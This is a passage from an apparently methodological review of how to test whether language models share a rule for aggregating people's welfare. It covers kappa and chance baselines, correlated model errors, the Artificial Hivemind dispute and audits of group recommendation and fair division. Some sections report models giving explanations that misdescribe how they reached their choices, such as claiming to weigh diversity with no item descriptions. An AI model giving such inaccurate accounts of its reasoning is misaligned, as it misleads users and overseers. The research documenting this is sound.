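The raw agreement of 72% sounds high. But two models that each picked the sum winner in a random 80% of cases would agree 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the time. Cohen's κ, the usual correction for chance, expresses the excess as a share of the largest excess possible:

κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.72 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.125

A κ of 0 means chance-level agreement, and 1 means perfect agreement. With 100 cases, the standard error here is about 0.14, so a κ of 0.125 is indistinguishable from 0. It would take about 500 cases for 0.125 to be two standard errors above 0.

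Suppose each model repeats its answer 80% of the time when asked again. The same formula gives (0.80 − 0.68) / 0.32 = 0.375. Two models this inconsistent would average a κ of 0.375 even if they had the same probability of picking the sum winner in every case, so 0.375 is a fairer benchmark for 0.125 than 1 is. If repeated answers are independent draws, the ratio 0.125 / 0.375, or one third, is the correlation across cases between the models' probabilities of picking the sum winner. The models have something in common, but much less than they would with the same rule and the same precision.

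Neither κ reflects the fact that both models prefer the sum 80% of the time, although that preference could be the rule a researcher is looking for. If two models always pick the option with the larger sum, they agree in every case, but chance agreement is also 100%, so κ is undefined (zero divided by zero). If each model picks the other option once in 100 cases, and they do so in different cases, κ is about −0.01, even though each model chooses as a utilitarian would in 99 of the 100 cases.

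One way around this problem is to record the answers as "option A" or "option B", with the sum winner under each label equally often. Each model then picks A about half the time, so chance agreement falls to 50%. The same 72% agreement now gives a κ of 0.44, and self-agreement gives 0.60. A κ is hard to interpret unless its coding is reported, because the earlier coding tests whether the models depart from the sum in the same cases, while this one tests whether they choose the same options for any reason.

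Low agreement doesn't rule out a common rule either. Two models that both have an α of 1 and a precision of 1 in the logistic formula would agree only 54% of the time on the earlier cases, which set (4, 4) against (1, 9), (2, 8) and (3, 6), because two of the three are ties or nearly so at that α. A utilitarian with the same precision would agree with either model 47% of the time. Researchers can simulate their own cases this way to learn how much agreement to expect from models that share a rule and from models that don't.

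### Utilities, parameters and clusters

A researcher can also estimate how highly each model values every option and correlate the two models' values, instead of comparing their choices. This uses more information than comparing choices, and the correlation isn't affected if one model's values are on a larger scale. But different sensible rules produce similar values for most options. If two people's welfare levels are independent and spread evenly over a range, the utilitarian sum and maximin have a correlation of 0.87, even though they are at opposite ends of the α scale. A high correlation between models therefore needs checking against the correlation that rival rules would produce on the same options. This applies to claims that models' utilities converge as models become more capable, which rest on measures of this kind.

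Comparing fitted parameters tests more directly whether models share a rule, but equal differences in α are not equally important. Raising α from 0 to 1 lowers the equal outcome that is as good as (1, 9) from 5 points of welfare each to 3, while raising it from 5 to 10 lowers that outcome only from 1.19 to 1.08. Differences between models are therefore easier to interpret in points of welfare than in α. To claim that two models have the same α, a researcher should also decide beforehand what difference would be too small to matter, then show that the margin of error excludes anything larger.

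Clustering sorts models or answers into groups of similar members. The algorithm will usually return groups even if the data contain none, and the number of groups depends heavily on the method. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) applied three clustering methods to metaphors that 15 models had written on 12 topics. One method found 22 to 41 clusters per topic, another 6 to 17, and the third 4 to 23.

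### What to count as chance

The largest comparisons between models use exam questions with known answers. Agreement on correct answers is uninformative there, since two accurate models will agree simply by being right. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, therefore looked only at questions that both models in a pair had got wrong:

| Data | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected if wrong answers are equally likely |
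|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42.3% | 12.7% |

These figures correspond to κ values of about 0.40 and 0.34. On HuggingFace, sharing a developer was associated with 6.6 points more agreement, and sharing a base architecture with 7.6 points more. More accurate models agreed more on their errors even after Kim and colleagues controlled for these factors.

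They also had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, a task closer to welfare judgements because there is no answer key. The models' ratings tended to differ from human ratings in the same direction, but these correlated "errors" may reflect a standard that the models share and the human raters don't. In a simulated market, 20 employers each used a randomly chosen model and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. About 20% of applicants got no interview, compared with about 0.3% if the rankings were independent.

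The 33% and 12.7% figures are based on the assumption that all wrong answers are equally likely to be chosen, which is seldom true of exam questions. Easy questions cause a related problem. In the invented example, suppose that the sum winner is so far ahead in half of the 100 cases that every model picks it, and that each model picks it in 60% of the rest. Each model still picks the sum winner in 80% of cases overall, but chance agreement is now 100% in the easy half and 52% in the other, or 76% on average. The observed 72% is below that, so κ drops from 0.125 to −0.17, even though the models' answers are the same.

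Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, found the same effect in real data from the two leaderboards. ("Monoculture" is the term for models agreeing too much.) Earlier nulls had mainly allowed for each model's accuracy. Jo and colleagues used item response theory, a method from educational testing in which the probability of a correct answer depends on the test-taker's ability and the question's difficulty. They treated each answer choice as a separate item, which also accounts for some wrong answers being more tempting than others. Once the null included difficulty, the excess correlation between models shrank substantially, and in some cases went from strongly positive to slightly negative.

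A low correlation doesn't show that models are independent, because difficulty is estimated from the models' own answers. If the models are all similar, the method attributes their shared mistakes to hard questions. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, which probably have much in common, the correlation between them nearly disappeared. It reappeared as they added other companies' models. Similarly, 40 random forests, a simpler kind of prediction program, looked uncorrelated until the analysis included other kinds of program.

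Jo and colleagues also prove that a sufficiently flexible null model can account for any pattern of agreement. They leave open whether the Helm models form a monoculture. They conclude that there is some monoculture among the HuggingFace models, because those models fall into two groups that correspond more closely to who built them than to what they are good at.

This matters even more for welfare rules, because a case's "difficulty" is part of the evidence for a shared rule. Two models with the same α lean towards the sum in the same cases because the gains and losses in those cases affect them in the same way. A null that estimates each case's pull from the models' answers will explain away this agreement, so the results won't show the shared rule. Jo and colleagues advise deciding on theoretical grounds what the null may explain away, then checking whether the conclusion holds under other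 reasonable nulls. A null for welfare cases could reasonably account for option order, wording and misread numbers, but should not account for the size of the gains and losses.

### Models that are not independent observations

Ten models from one company are not ten separate pieces of evidence that models share a rule. Product names are also not a reliable way to tell which models are related. On Helm, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement connecting the two models.

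Even when models are unrelated, comparing them in pairs provides less evidence than the number of pairs suggests. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared 38 models, which form 703 pairs. Each model appears in 37 pairs, so one unusual model can shift 37 results. To calculate margins of error that account for this overlap, they repeatedly drew 38 models at random with replacement, rebuilt the pairs from each draw and recalculated the result. Drawing pairs at random would have treated the 703 pairs as independent.

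Tieman and Markou also corrected for chance more carefully than by assuming uniform guessing. Every model answered each question five times, giving up to 25 comparisons per question for each pair. For each pair, they used the other 36 models to estimate how often two wrong answers to a given question coincide. They then measured how differently the models write by testing how much a compression program saved by processing two models' texts together, after allowing for which characters the texts contain. Average κ was 0.167 among the pairs with the most similar writing and 0.086 among the least similar. Even models that write quite differently therefore made the same mistakes slightly more often than this baseline predicts.

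A baseline taken from the other models would be a poor way to test whether all models share a welfare rule. If they did, the other 36 would already show the resulting agreement, and κ would be close to zero for every pair. Such a baseline is better for finding pairs that are unusually alike.

### The Artificial Hivemind dispute

In 2025 Jiang and colleagues argued in *Artificial Hivemind* that language models converge on a narrow range of answers to open-ended requests. In their best-known example, they asked 25 models for a metaphor involving time, 50 times each, and reported that the answers formed two clusters, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". They measured similarity by converting each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content, and comparing the directions of the embeddings, with a score of 1 meaning the same direction. They counted scores above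 0.8 as convergence. Their baseline was answers to unrelated requests, which typically score about 0.11.

Schaeffer and colleagues object that any two sensible answers to the same request will score higher than that comparison, because they share a topic, a language and roughly a length. For a stricter baseline, they compared answers to the same request that express different ideas, such as a river metaphor and a thief metaphor for time. These pairs typically scored 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of them exceeded 0.8. In the original study, 61.2% of pairs exceeded 0.8, even with a sampling method intended to increase variety. The models' answers are still two to three times as likely to pass that threshold as the pairs in the stricter baseline, so part of the effect remains.

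Schaeffer and colleagues did not find the two clusters when they had a language model identify what each answer compares time to. In 750 new answers from 15 models, 80.5% mentioned a river and 13.6% a weaver. In 2,150 answers that Jiang and colleagues shared with them, the figures were 90.2% and 3.3%. The answers have one dominant idea and many rare ones. This is hardly evidence of variety, and Schaeffer and colleagues say they don't dispute that the answers are concentrated.

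Another of the original measurements lacked a reference level. Jiang and colleagues pooled 1,250 answers to a request, took the 50 most similar and found that they came from about eight models. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the count would be 1 if every model wrote in its own distinct way and about 22 if the models were indistinguishable. Nobody knows what count a set of diverse writers would produce.

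Neither study can show whether models are more uniform than people, because neither has usable human answers to the same requests. People have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, so the models may be reproducing a common human habit. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with crowdworkers but did not use the submissions because they suspected that most came from language models. They conclude that the published evidence doesn't establish the hivemind, but they don't rule it out.

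The dispute is a reason to compare models' welfare judgements by their choices rather than by the wording of their replies. Two models that recommend different restaurants to the same group will still discuss the same people, budgets and tastes, so their replies may have very similar embeddings.

### Seror's shared core

*The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models* (Seror, 2025) is the broadest attempt to test for a common moral preference. In October 2024, Seror asked 39 models to rate five statements from 0 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The statements were about risking harm to a few people to save many, withholding the truth, letting machines make moral decisions, using personal data without consent, and restricting autonomy for the sake of overall welfare.

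After one unrestricted round, each model faced 160 rounds in which it had to choose one of 100 complete sets of answers. All the sets in a round satisfied one equation, so moving one answer in a given direction meant conceding something on another, much as buying more of one good leaves less money for the rest. Seror could therefore test the choices for consistency using the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP). He compared each model's consistency score with those of 1,000 simulated random choosers given the same options. Seven of the 39 models scored higher than at least 95% of the random choosers. About two would do so by luck, so most of these seven results probably reflect real consistency, but the other 32 models were not clearly distinguishable from random choosers.

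Seror then fitted a utility function to each of the seven models, with an ideal answer and a weight for every statement. The ideal answers all lay between 2.2 and 3.06, close to the scale's midpoint of 2.5. He takes this as a preliminary sign of uniformity, but the menus were arranged almost symmetrically around the midpoint, so random choices would also average about 2.5. Llama 3.2 1B answered 0 to all five statements when its choices were unrestricted, yet its fitted ideals ranged from 2.2 to 2.8. Seror suggests that it may have been censoring itself in the unrestricted round, but its later choices may instead have been mostly noise.

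Because none of the seven was fully consistent, Seror relied more on a second method that doesn't need a utility function for each model. It has four steps:

1. Draw 20 rounds at random from each of the seven models and pool the choices.
2. Find the largest group of models whose pooled choices pass a relaxed version of the consistency test, and call that group a type.
3. Repeat with the remaining models until every model belongs to a type.
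4. Do all of this 500 times, and define the similarity of two models as the share of draws in which they land in the same type.

Similarities ranged from 24%, for GPT-4 and Llama 3.2 1B, to 48%, for each pair among Claude 3 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Qwen 1.5 110B. Seror's text gives an average of 30%, but the values in his table average 35%. If models are linked when their similarity is at least 25%, six of the seven are all linked to one another. At 45%, only Claude, Gemini and Qwen remain linked. Seror calls the connected network at the lower thresholds the "shared core".

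Two models of the same type don't necessarily give the same answers. Seror notes that they can make substantially different decisions and still pass the joint test. He also doesn't report how much similarity to expect by chance, but we can estimate it roughly. If a draw splits seven models into groups of four, two and one, 7 of the 21 pairs share a type. Models sorted into such groups at random would therefore have an average similarity of 33%, about what Seror found. The average reflects the size of the groups and is little evidence of common values.

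The differences between pairs are more informative, since chance variation over 500 draws is only about two percentage points. But they may partly reflect how consistent each model's own choices are, because erratic choices are hard to reconcile with another model's, whatever values lie behind them. Llama 3.2 1B, the apparent outlier, was the least self-consistent of the seven models, and Gemini 1.5 Flash, the most self-consistent, had the highest average similarity to the others.

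### The same verdict on different grounds

Even when agreement on verdicts is measured well, it doesn't show whether models agree on the reasons. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) had people and seven models judge 500 short moral cases. For 300 of the cases, the people and models also chose the reasons for their judgement from fixed lists. Three people judged each case. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 matched the majority verdict in 88.3% to 88.9% of cases. These models agreed with one another 91.2% of the time, slightly more often than the people did (88.1%).

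The reported κ values also depend heavily on the estimate of chance agreement. The three models' κ with the human majority ranges from 0.849 to 0.857, while the people's κ with one another is 0.755. The implied chance agreement is about 22% in the first calculation and about 51% in the second, probably because the first pools the verdict labels of five kinds of case. If it were 51% in both, the models' κ would be about 0.77, close to the human figure. A model's overall agreement can also be much higher than its agreement on one kind of case. Gemma 12B matched the majority in 78.5% of all cases but in only 50.5% of those that asked which of two options was better for overall welfare, about the rate expected from random guessing.

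Agreement on grounds was much lower. Where participants could select several moral principles, Machidon and colleagues divided the number that two of them had both chosen by the number that either had chosen:

| Overlap in chosen principles | Between people | Between the three leading models | Between people and models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday wrongdoing | 0.420 | 0.687 | 0.350 |
| Duties and excuses | 0.265 | 0.478 | 0.235 |

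In one case, the question is whether a driver should pay cash at a toll booth, and the driver's excuse is "No because I stole this car." Every person and every model rejected the excuse, but two of the three people classed it as irrelevant to the duty to pay, while all the models classed it as morally wrong. Across the cases about duties, people also chose "irrelevant" most often (37.9%), and the leading models chose "morally wrong" most often (57.0%).

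People also disagree with one another about principles, so the overlap figure of 0.350 alone makes the gap between people and models look wider than it is. It is not far below the human level of 0.420. The difference in how often each group picks "irrelevant" is stronger evidence of a gap. All the people came from a pool of five annotators with a broadly Central European background, so other groups might give different reasons.

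The leading models' verdicts and cited principles overlap more than people's do. This is some evidence that models from three companies share an outlook, but it covers only the models' stated verdicts and reasons. Machidon and colleagues caution that a stated reason may not be what produced the verdict. For example, a model could cite fairness every time it recommends (4, 4) over (1, 9), yet choose (1, 9) when the options are listed in the opposite order.

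## Choosing one option for a group

The simplest task that needs an aggregation rule is picking one option for several people when the prompt lists everyone's ratings. The model doesn't have to guess how well off anyone would be or divide anything among them.

### Three current models on the same conflicts

In the August 2026 audit that supplied the (1, 9) against (4, 4) case, Du tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen 3.6 Plus on two sets of 1,000 cases. In each case, two users had rated five options and wanted to choose one together. The synthetic set used random whole-number ratings from 0 to 10. The other used real ratings, from 0.5 to 5 stars, by pairs of people who had rated the same five films on MovieLens, a film-rating website. In 600 cases of each set, the utilitarian sum and maximin each had a single winner, and the winners differed. The other 400 cases in each set were controls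 in which the two rules agreed.

Each model received each case under three conditions. In the first, the user only asked for a recommendation. In the second, the user told the model not to decide how to trade off the two people's preferences, and to check with the user when different methods gave different answers. In the third, the user let the model choose a reasonable method and asked it to explain the method briefly.

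The models hardly differed in whether they made a recommendation on the conflict cases. With the plain prompt, they recommended one option 93% to 98% of the time. When the user kept the choice of method, they recommended an option in only one of 3,600 answers. In nearly all the others, they explained which option was best under each method and asked the user to pick. When the user delegated the choice, they always recommended something. The models did differ in which option they recommended. The table shows the share of recommendations that matched the sum winner. Nearly all the others matched the maximin winner.

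| Model | Synthetic, plain prompt | Synthetic, delegated | MovieLens, plain prompt | MovieLens, delegated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.5% | 79.2% | 55.6% | 58.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.9% | 52.8% | 26.9% | 40.5% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 59.2% | 81.0% | 60.9% | 86.0% |

Models that share a rule should at least make the same choices, and these models do not. In the delegated MovieLens cases, the gap between Qwen's and Claude's shares means that they recommended different films at least 45% of the time. Inability to apply the rules can't explain this difference, because all three models picked the correct winner in all 1,500 trials when Du named the rule to use on 250 of the synthetic conflicts.

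Delegation didn't make the models agree either. On cases that a model answered in both conditions, delegation moved Claude towards the sum by 8.5 percentage points in the synthetic set and 13.1 on MovieLens, and Qwen by 22.3 and 24.9. GPT moved 13.8 points away from the sum in the synthetic set and showed no reliable change on MovieLens. Only the delegating prompt included a request for an explanation, which may account for some of these changes. With delegation, GPT and Qwen were 28 points apart on MovieLens but within two points of each other on the synthetic cases, so a researcher who had tested only the synthetic cases might have concluded that they share a rule.

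GPT's 95.5% under the plain prompt also excludes the cases where it made no recommendation, which Du's totals imply were about 70 of the 600 synthetic conflicts. GPT leaned less towards the sum in those cases. When it had to choose in the delegated condition, it picked the sum winner in about 61% of them, compared with 82% of the others.

### Why the shares are not stable policies

Du describes these percentages as behaviour under particular conditions rather than stable policies, partly because the models didn't always repeat their own choices. When Du ran an identical prompt twice on 250 conflict cases, the choice changed in 8.0% of cases for GPT, 20.4% for Claude and 10.0% for Qwen. These rates are the baseline for judging disagreement between models, and the gap between Qwen and Claude is well above them. Presenting the same ratings as a choice of restaurant raised the rate to 15.2% for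 GPT and 17.6% for Qwen, while Claude's was almost unchanged at 20.0%.

The repeats also help to show whether a model's departures from the sum winner are random. A model that picked the sum winner in a random 95.5% of cases would change its choice between two runs 8.6% of the time, which is close to GPT's actual rate. If the 250 cases resemble the full set, GPT's rare departures look like slips with little connection to the ratings. If Claude and Qwen chose randomly at their own shares, they would change their choices in 49% and 48% of cases, far more than Du observed, so those two models mostly respond to something in the case itself.

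The models could be following a single rule somewhere between the sum and maximin. The Nash product, for example, selects (10, 4) over (6, 6), like the sum, and (4, 4) over (9, 1), like maximin. But given (10, 2), (8, 3) and (4, 4), it selects (8, 3), which neither of Du's rules does. Under the plain prompt, Claude chose an option that neither rule selects in 1.9% of its synthetic recommendations, and the other two models never did. Simulating the Nash product on Du's cases would show how often it selects such options, and so whether these rates are too low for the models to be using it.

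GPT's drop from 95.5% on synthetic cases to 55.6% on MovieLens is harder to explain. A model that always followed the sum would score 100% on both. A slightly higher α wouldn't account for the drop, because at α = 0.5 the sum winner still beats the maximin winner on MovieLens ratings, except in very lopsided cases such as (5, 1.5) against (3, 3). A sum winner on MovieLens can lead by as little as half a star, and GPT may treat such small leads as near ties and choose the more balanced option. Sorting the cases by the size of the lead would test this.

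The design uses only the sum and maximin as reference points, so a match with maximin could equally come from the Nash product or from a preference for small gaps. The pooled shares don't show whether a model favours the user who is speaking to it. The results also may not apply to larger groups, because two people can't form a majority.

The controls hint that the models consider more than these two rules. When both users had the same favourite, the models usually recommended it, even if the user had reserved the choice of method for themselves. When the favourites differed but the sum and maximin agreed on a winner, GPT recommended an option in 1.0% of cases, Qwen in 20.3% and Claude in 65.3%. The models therefore also differ on when a case requires choosing between rules.

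### Executing a rule on larger tables

Du's perfect execution scores come from tables of ten ratings. *The Pitfalls of Growing Group Complexity* (Waterschoot, Tintarev and Barile, 2025) tested four small open-weight models on tables of 10 to 400 ratings. Each prompt described one of four rules, and the study checked whether the model found the right option. The rules were the sum, maximin, approval voting (which counts ratings above a threshold) and "most pleasure" (which picks the option with the highest single rating).

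Phi-4, the largest model at 14 billion parameters, was right 83% of the time, Mistral 73%, and Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 56% each. Average accuracy across the models was 82% for most pleasure, 62% for the sum and 58% for maximin. Phi-4 made almost no mistakes up to 80 ratings, but all four models became less accurate from 100 ratings onwards. The scoring was lenient because any one of several tied winners counted as correct. This probably helped Mistral, which tended to list too many options.

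Layout also affected accuracy. With 200 ratings, Phi-4 was right 53% of the time when the prompt grouped them by option and 24% when it grouped them by person. Adding three worked examples to the prompt raised its accuracy on the 50-option tables from 57% to 85%.

These models are old and small, and current ones should handle bigger tables. But an execution check is only valid for tables of the size and layout it used, so Du's result doesn't apply to a table of 300 ratings.

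### Explanations and the choices they accompany

In *Consistent Explainers or Unreliable Narrators?* (2025), Waterschoot, Tintarev and Barile gave four small models no rule and asked for both a recommendation and an explanation of how the model had arrived at it. The 1,500 invented groups had four members each, who rated 25, 50 or 75 anonymous items at random from 0 to 100. The researchers compared each model's top ten with the lists that four rules would produce, using a score that reaches 1 for a perfect match and gives more weight to the top of the list. With 25 items, the averages were:

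| List from | Sum | Most pleasure | Maximin | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Mistral NeMo 12B | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Random choice | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

Waterschoot and colleagues conclude that the recommendations tended to resemble those from the sum rule, except for Gemma's, which were closer to most pleasure. The table supports only a loose resemblance, because the rules produce similar lists. If an item has four random ratings, their total correlates at 0.71 with both the lowest and the highest rating. So a model that ranked items purely by their total would also score well above chance on maximin and most pleasure. Cases designed so that the rules produced different lists would have separated them better.

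The models' explanations most often described averaging the ratings, which gives the same order as adding them because all four members rated every item. Phi-4's explanations mentioned averaging for 97% of the 25-item groups, and its lists did resemble the sum. Gemma's mentioned it for 74%, although its lists matched the highest single ratings better than the averages. Llama's mentioned it for only 21% and mostly gave a vague reason, such as the items being popular. With 75 items, Llama's explanations mentioned averaging 74% of the time, but its lists were less like the sum than before, at 0.77.

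With 75 items, Mistral claimed in 64% of cases to have considered diversity, although the items had only numbers, not titles or descriptions. The researchers sorted the explanations by keyword, which agreed reasonably well with their own reading of 100 of them (κ = 0.76), but they compared only overall percentages and didn't match each explanation to its list. Gemma's results still show why a shared explanation is weak evidence of a shared rule, since anyone who read only the explanations would have concluded that Gemma and Phi-4 both used averaging.

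### The utilitarian sum against the Nash product

Du's audit doesn't use the Nash product, but an earlier study, *Intuitions of Compromise* by Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), compared it directly with the sum. People and models chose the "best compromise" from three proposals by a local health department. Each proposal would benefit three equally large groups by different amounts, through shorter waits, shorter journeys, longer lives or cheaper visits.

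In the main set, every benefit was 1, 51 or 101. Maximizing the sum and maximizing the Nash product lead to different choices in only 162 of 19,657 possible cases, all of which compare (1, 101, 101), in some order, with (51, 51, 51). The first option has the larger sum, 203 against 153, and the second has the larger product. Maximin also favors the second, as does any inequality aversion (α) above about 0.47. Support for the "Nash" option in these cases is therefore evidence of at least that much inequality aversion, but not of the Nash product specifically.

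Some of the human participants saw charts. A bar chart showed each proposal's total as an area, and a three-dimensional chart showed its product as a volume. With charts, people picked the Nash option in 67% to 76% of conflict answers and the sum option in 11% to 18%. They picked Nash most often with the area chart, even though it might have nudged them towards the sum. People also preferred the Nash option in other cases that set it against maximin, so the human result is more specific than the main conflicts alone could show. The participants were American crowdworkers, and only one applicant in five passed the entry test on reading the charts.

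Moore and colleagues gave the same cases to five models. The table compares the models with people who saw no charts. Random guessing would score 33% in each column.

| Chooser | Nash option in conflicts | Sum option in conflicts | Best option when the rules agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 54% | 17% | 42% |
| GPT-4 | 88% | 0% | 40% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 93% | 0% | 45% |
| Claude 2.1 | 94% | 0% | 23% |
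| GPT-3.5 | 74% | 1% | 30% |
| davinci-002 | 28% | 39% | 20% |

Four of the five models strongly favoured the Nash option, but did little better than guessing, or worse, when both rules recommended the same proposal. Moore and colleagues infer that neither rule was driving the models' choices. All the models except davinci-002 could do the calculations reasonably well when asked for the largest area or volume, so this is again a difference between applying a rule and choosing one. Models that looked for the most even proposal would fit the pattern. They would always select (51, 51, 51) when the two rules conflicted, and would also select it over (101, 101, 51), which both rules rank higher. The word "compromise" may encourage models to look for evenness.

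The researchers also say the agreement cases are where GPT-4 diverges from people. That is true when people had charts and GPT-4 had a written description of the sum (73% for people, 45% for GPT-4). Without any aid, people did no better than GPT-4 or Claude 3 Opus. In a second set, with benefits from 1 to 101, GPT-4 did pick the jointly best option more often than chance.

Newer models replaced all five of these long ago, and comparing their results with Du's can't show a trend. GPT-4 never chose the sum option and GPT-5.6 Sol chose it in most synthetic cases, but the studies used different prompts, numbers and alternative rules. One newer test, *GT-HarmBench* (2026), uses both the sum and the Nash product to score outcomes in two-player games, but the model is one of the players rather than a planner choosing for the group.

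### Rules that vary with the group

A model might also use different rules for different groups and still be consistent. People's ideas of fairness seem to depend on how a group's preferences are arranged. In *Consensus vs. Dissent*, Waterschoot, Tintarev and Barile (2026) built a system that takes this into account. They fine-tuned two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B, on 890 human judgements of restaurant recommendations for groups of five. In these judgements, people rated from −3 to 3 how fair a recommendation was, how satisfied the group would be and whether its members would agree on it.

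Before this training, the two models rated fairness very differently. Llama averaged 1.82 and OLMo −0.18, while humans averaged 0.55. This gap is further evidence against a common standard. After training, Llama averaged 0.39 and OLMo 0.33, but the models may still disagree about which recommendations are fair.

The system then used the trained OLMo to choose among six rules. For each group, it had OLMo rate each rule's recommendation five times and chose the rule with the highest average rating. Across 16 groups, it chose the sum six times, a turn-taking rule four times, maximin and most pleasure twice each, and approval voting and majority voting once each. It chose only the sum or turn-taking in groups with one dissenter, and a different rule for each of the four groups split into two camps.

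The researchers showed the results to 284 new participants, who rated the system's picks at 0.82 for fairness, against 0.61 for turn-taking, 0.51 for the sum and 0.48 for maximin. Turn-taking scored slightly higher than the system's picks on satisfaction, at 0.70 against 0.68. Overall, the differences between methods were not statistically significant on either measure. However, the effect of the method depended significantly on the type of group, and in groups with two camps, participants rated the system's picks as clearly fairer than the sum's.

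If human judgements depend on the type of group, a model trained to imitate them may follow the sum in one type and maximin in another without being inconsistent. Two models could then share a way of choosing a rule for each type of group, even though no single α fits either model. To test this, researchers would have to compare models separately on groups with a lone dissenter, groups with two camps and groups with no clear pattern. Each case would need at least three people.

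## Dividing goods and assigning tasks

Dividing goods is harder for a model than picking one restaurant for a group, where everybody gets the same thing. The model has to decide who gets what, so one person may envy another's share, and it usually has to come up with the division itself instead of picking from a short list. If three people share six goods, and each good can go to any of them or to nobody, there are 4⁶ = 4,096 possible divisions. A model may therefore fail to propose the fairest division simply because it didn't find it.

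### Three goods, two people

Hosseini and Khanna (2025), in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, use a small case to show how far apart the fairness criteria can be. Two people value three goods as follows:

| | Good 1 | Good 2 | Good 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 45 | 20 | 35 |
| Person 2 | 35 | 40 | 25 |

The planner may leave goods unassigned. Four of the possible divisions stand out:

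| Person 1 gets | Person 2 gets | Welfare | What it achieves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goods 1 and 3 | Good 2 | (80, 40) | Largest total |
| Good 1 | Goods 2 and 3 | (45, 65) | Best outcome for the worst-off person |
| Good 1 | Good 2 | (45, 40) | No envy |
| Good 3 | Good 1 | (35, 35) | Perfectly equal welfare |

Every division that uses all three goods leaves someone envious. For example, at (80, 40), person 2 values their own share at 40 and the other person's at 60. Avoiding envy requires leaving a good unused. Perfect equality does too, and it lowers total welfare from 120 to 70.

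A planner whose inequality aversion (α) is below about 2.1 picks (80, 40), and one with a higher α picks (45, 65). The Nash product, which corresponds to α = 1, is 3,200 for (80, 40) and 2,925 for (45, 65), so here it favors the same division as the utilitarian sum. No α selects either of the other two divisions, because each leaves at least one person worse off, and no one better off, than some division that uses all the goods.

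### Generating a division and selecting one

Hosseini and Khanna took ten cases from a 2007 questionnaire by Dorothea Herreiner and Clemens Puppe and gave them to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro. They asked each model for the fairest division 100 times per case and compared the answers with those of the original human respondents. Newer models replaced all four long ago, so the results now matter mainly for what they show about testing.

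In one case, only one division gives everyone exactly the same welfare. That division was people's most common answer, at 32.6%. GPT-4o proposed it once in 100 attempts, and the other three models never did.

In nearly all the cases, equalising welfare means rejecting a division that would be better for someone and worse for nobody. The models might simply have refused to waste anything. But they also neglected equality in a case where it wastes nothing. Three people share three goods and 5 units of money, each unit worth one point of welfare:

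| | Good 1 | Good 2 | Good 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 45 | 30 | 25 |
| Person 2 | 35 | 40 | 25 |
| Person 3 | 50 | 5 | 45 |

If person 1 gets good 1, person 2 gets good 2 and person 3 gets good 3, their welfare is 45, 40 and 45. Giving the money to person 2 makes everyone equal at 45, but person 3 still envies person 1, whose good they value at 50. Giving the money to person 3 removes the envy but leaves welfare unequal, at 45, 40 and 50. Both divisions use everything and have the same total welfare, so the choice is only between equality and freedom from envy. Among the human respondents, 55.1% chose the equal division and 12.7% the envy-free one. GPT-4o proposed the equal division in 8% of its answers and Gemini in 2%, while Claude and Llama never proposed it. Gemini was the only model to propose the envy-free division, in 4% of its answers.

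GPT-4o and Claude favored equality much more often when Hosseini and Khanna had them choose from a list instead of proposing a division themselves. For five cases, Hosseini and Khanna listed four or five ready-made divisions, mostly the ones people had proposed most often, and asked the models to select the fairest. GPT-4o selected the perfectly equal division in more than 60% of its answers in every case, and Claude in more than 70% in every case but one. In one case, GPT-4o had proposed the equal division only once in 100 attempts and Claude never had, but both selected it from the list more than 80% of the time. Gemini and Llama still rarely chose equality. Across the five cases, Gemini selected the equal division in less than 2% of its answers and Llama in less than 1%. Gemini mostly selected the division with the largest total.

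All four models appeared to disregard equality when they generated divisions themselves, but they split into two groups when they selected from menus. The rule that best describes GPT-4o's choices depends on whether it was generating a division or selecting one.

The reversal most likely occurred because GPT-4o and Claude had trouble finding equal divisions. In their explanations, the models described giving goods one at a time to people who value them highly. This procedure often produces a large total or an envy-free division but seldom equal welfare, which depends on how all the goods are divided. Hosseini and Khanna also told the models that they cared about minimising inequality, which in effect tested whether the models could find equal divisions when aiming for them. GPT-4o then succeeded in about 17% of its answers, and the other models almost never did. Their failure to produce equal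 divisions unprompted is therefore weak evidence about their values.

Difficulty may not explain everything, however. The researchers also tried a prompt that listed the fair and efficient divisions of an example case before presenting a new one. GPT-4o and Claude then found more equal divisions in some cases, but not in a case where the equal division differed from the one best for the worst-off person. Difficulty also doesn't explain why Gemini and Llama passed over equal divisions that were among the options they were given.

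A model following a simple procedure can also appear to be applying a principle of fairness. Claude returned envy-free divisions in 51.1% of its answers, compared with 43.8% for people. Hosseini and Khanna trace this to a habit of giving each person the single item they value most and, if necessary, discarding the rest, so it may not reflect a particular dislike of envy. Similarly, when everyone valued the goods identically, all the models except GPT-4o split the money evenly, which looked fair but left people who had received better goods ahead.

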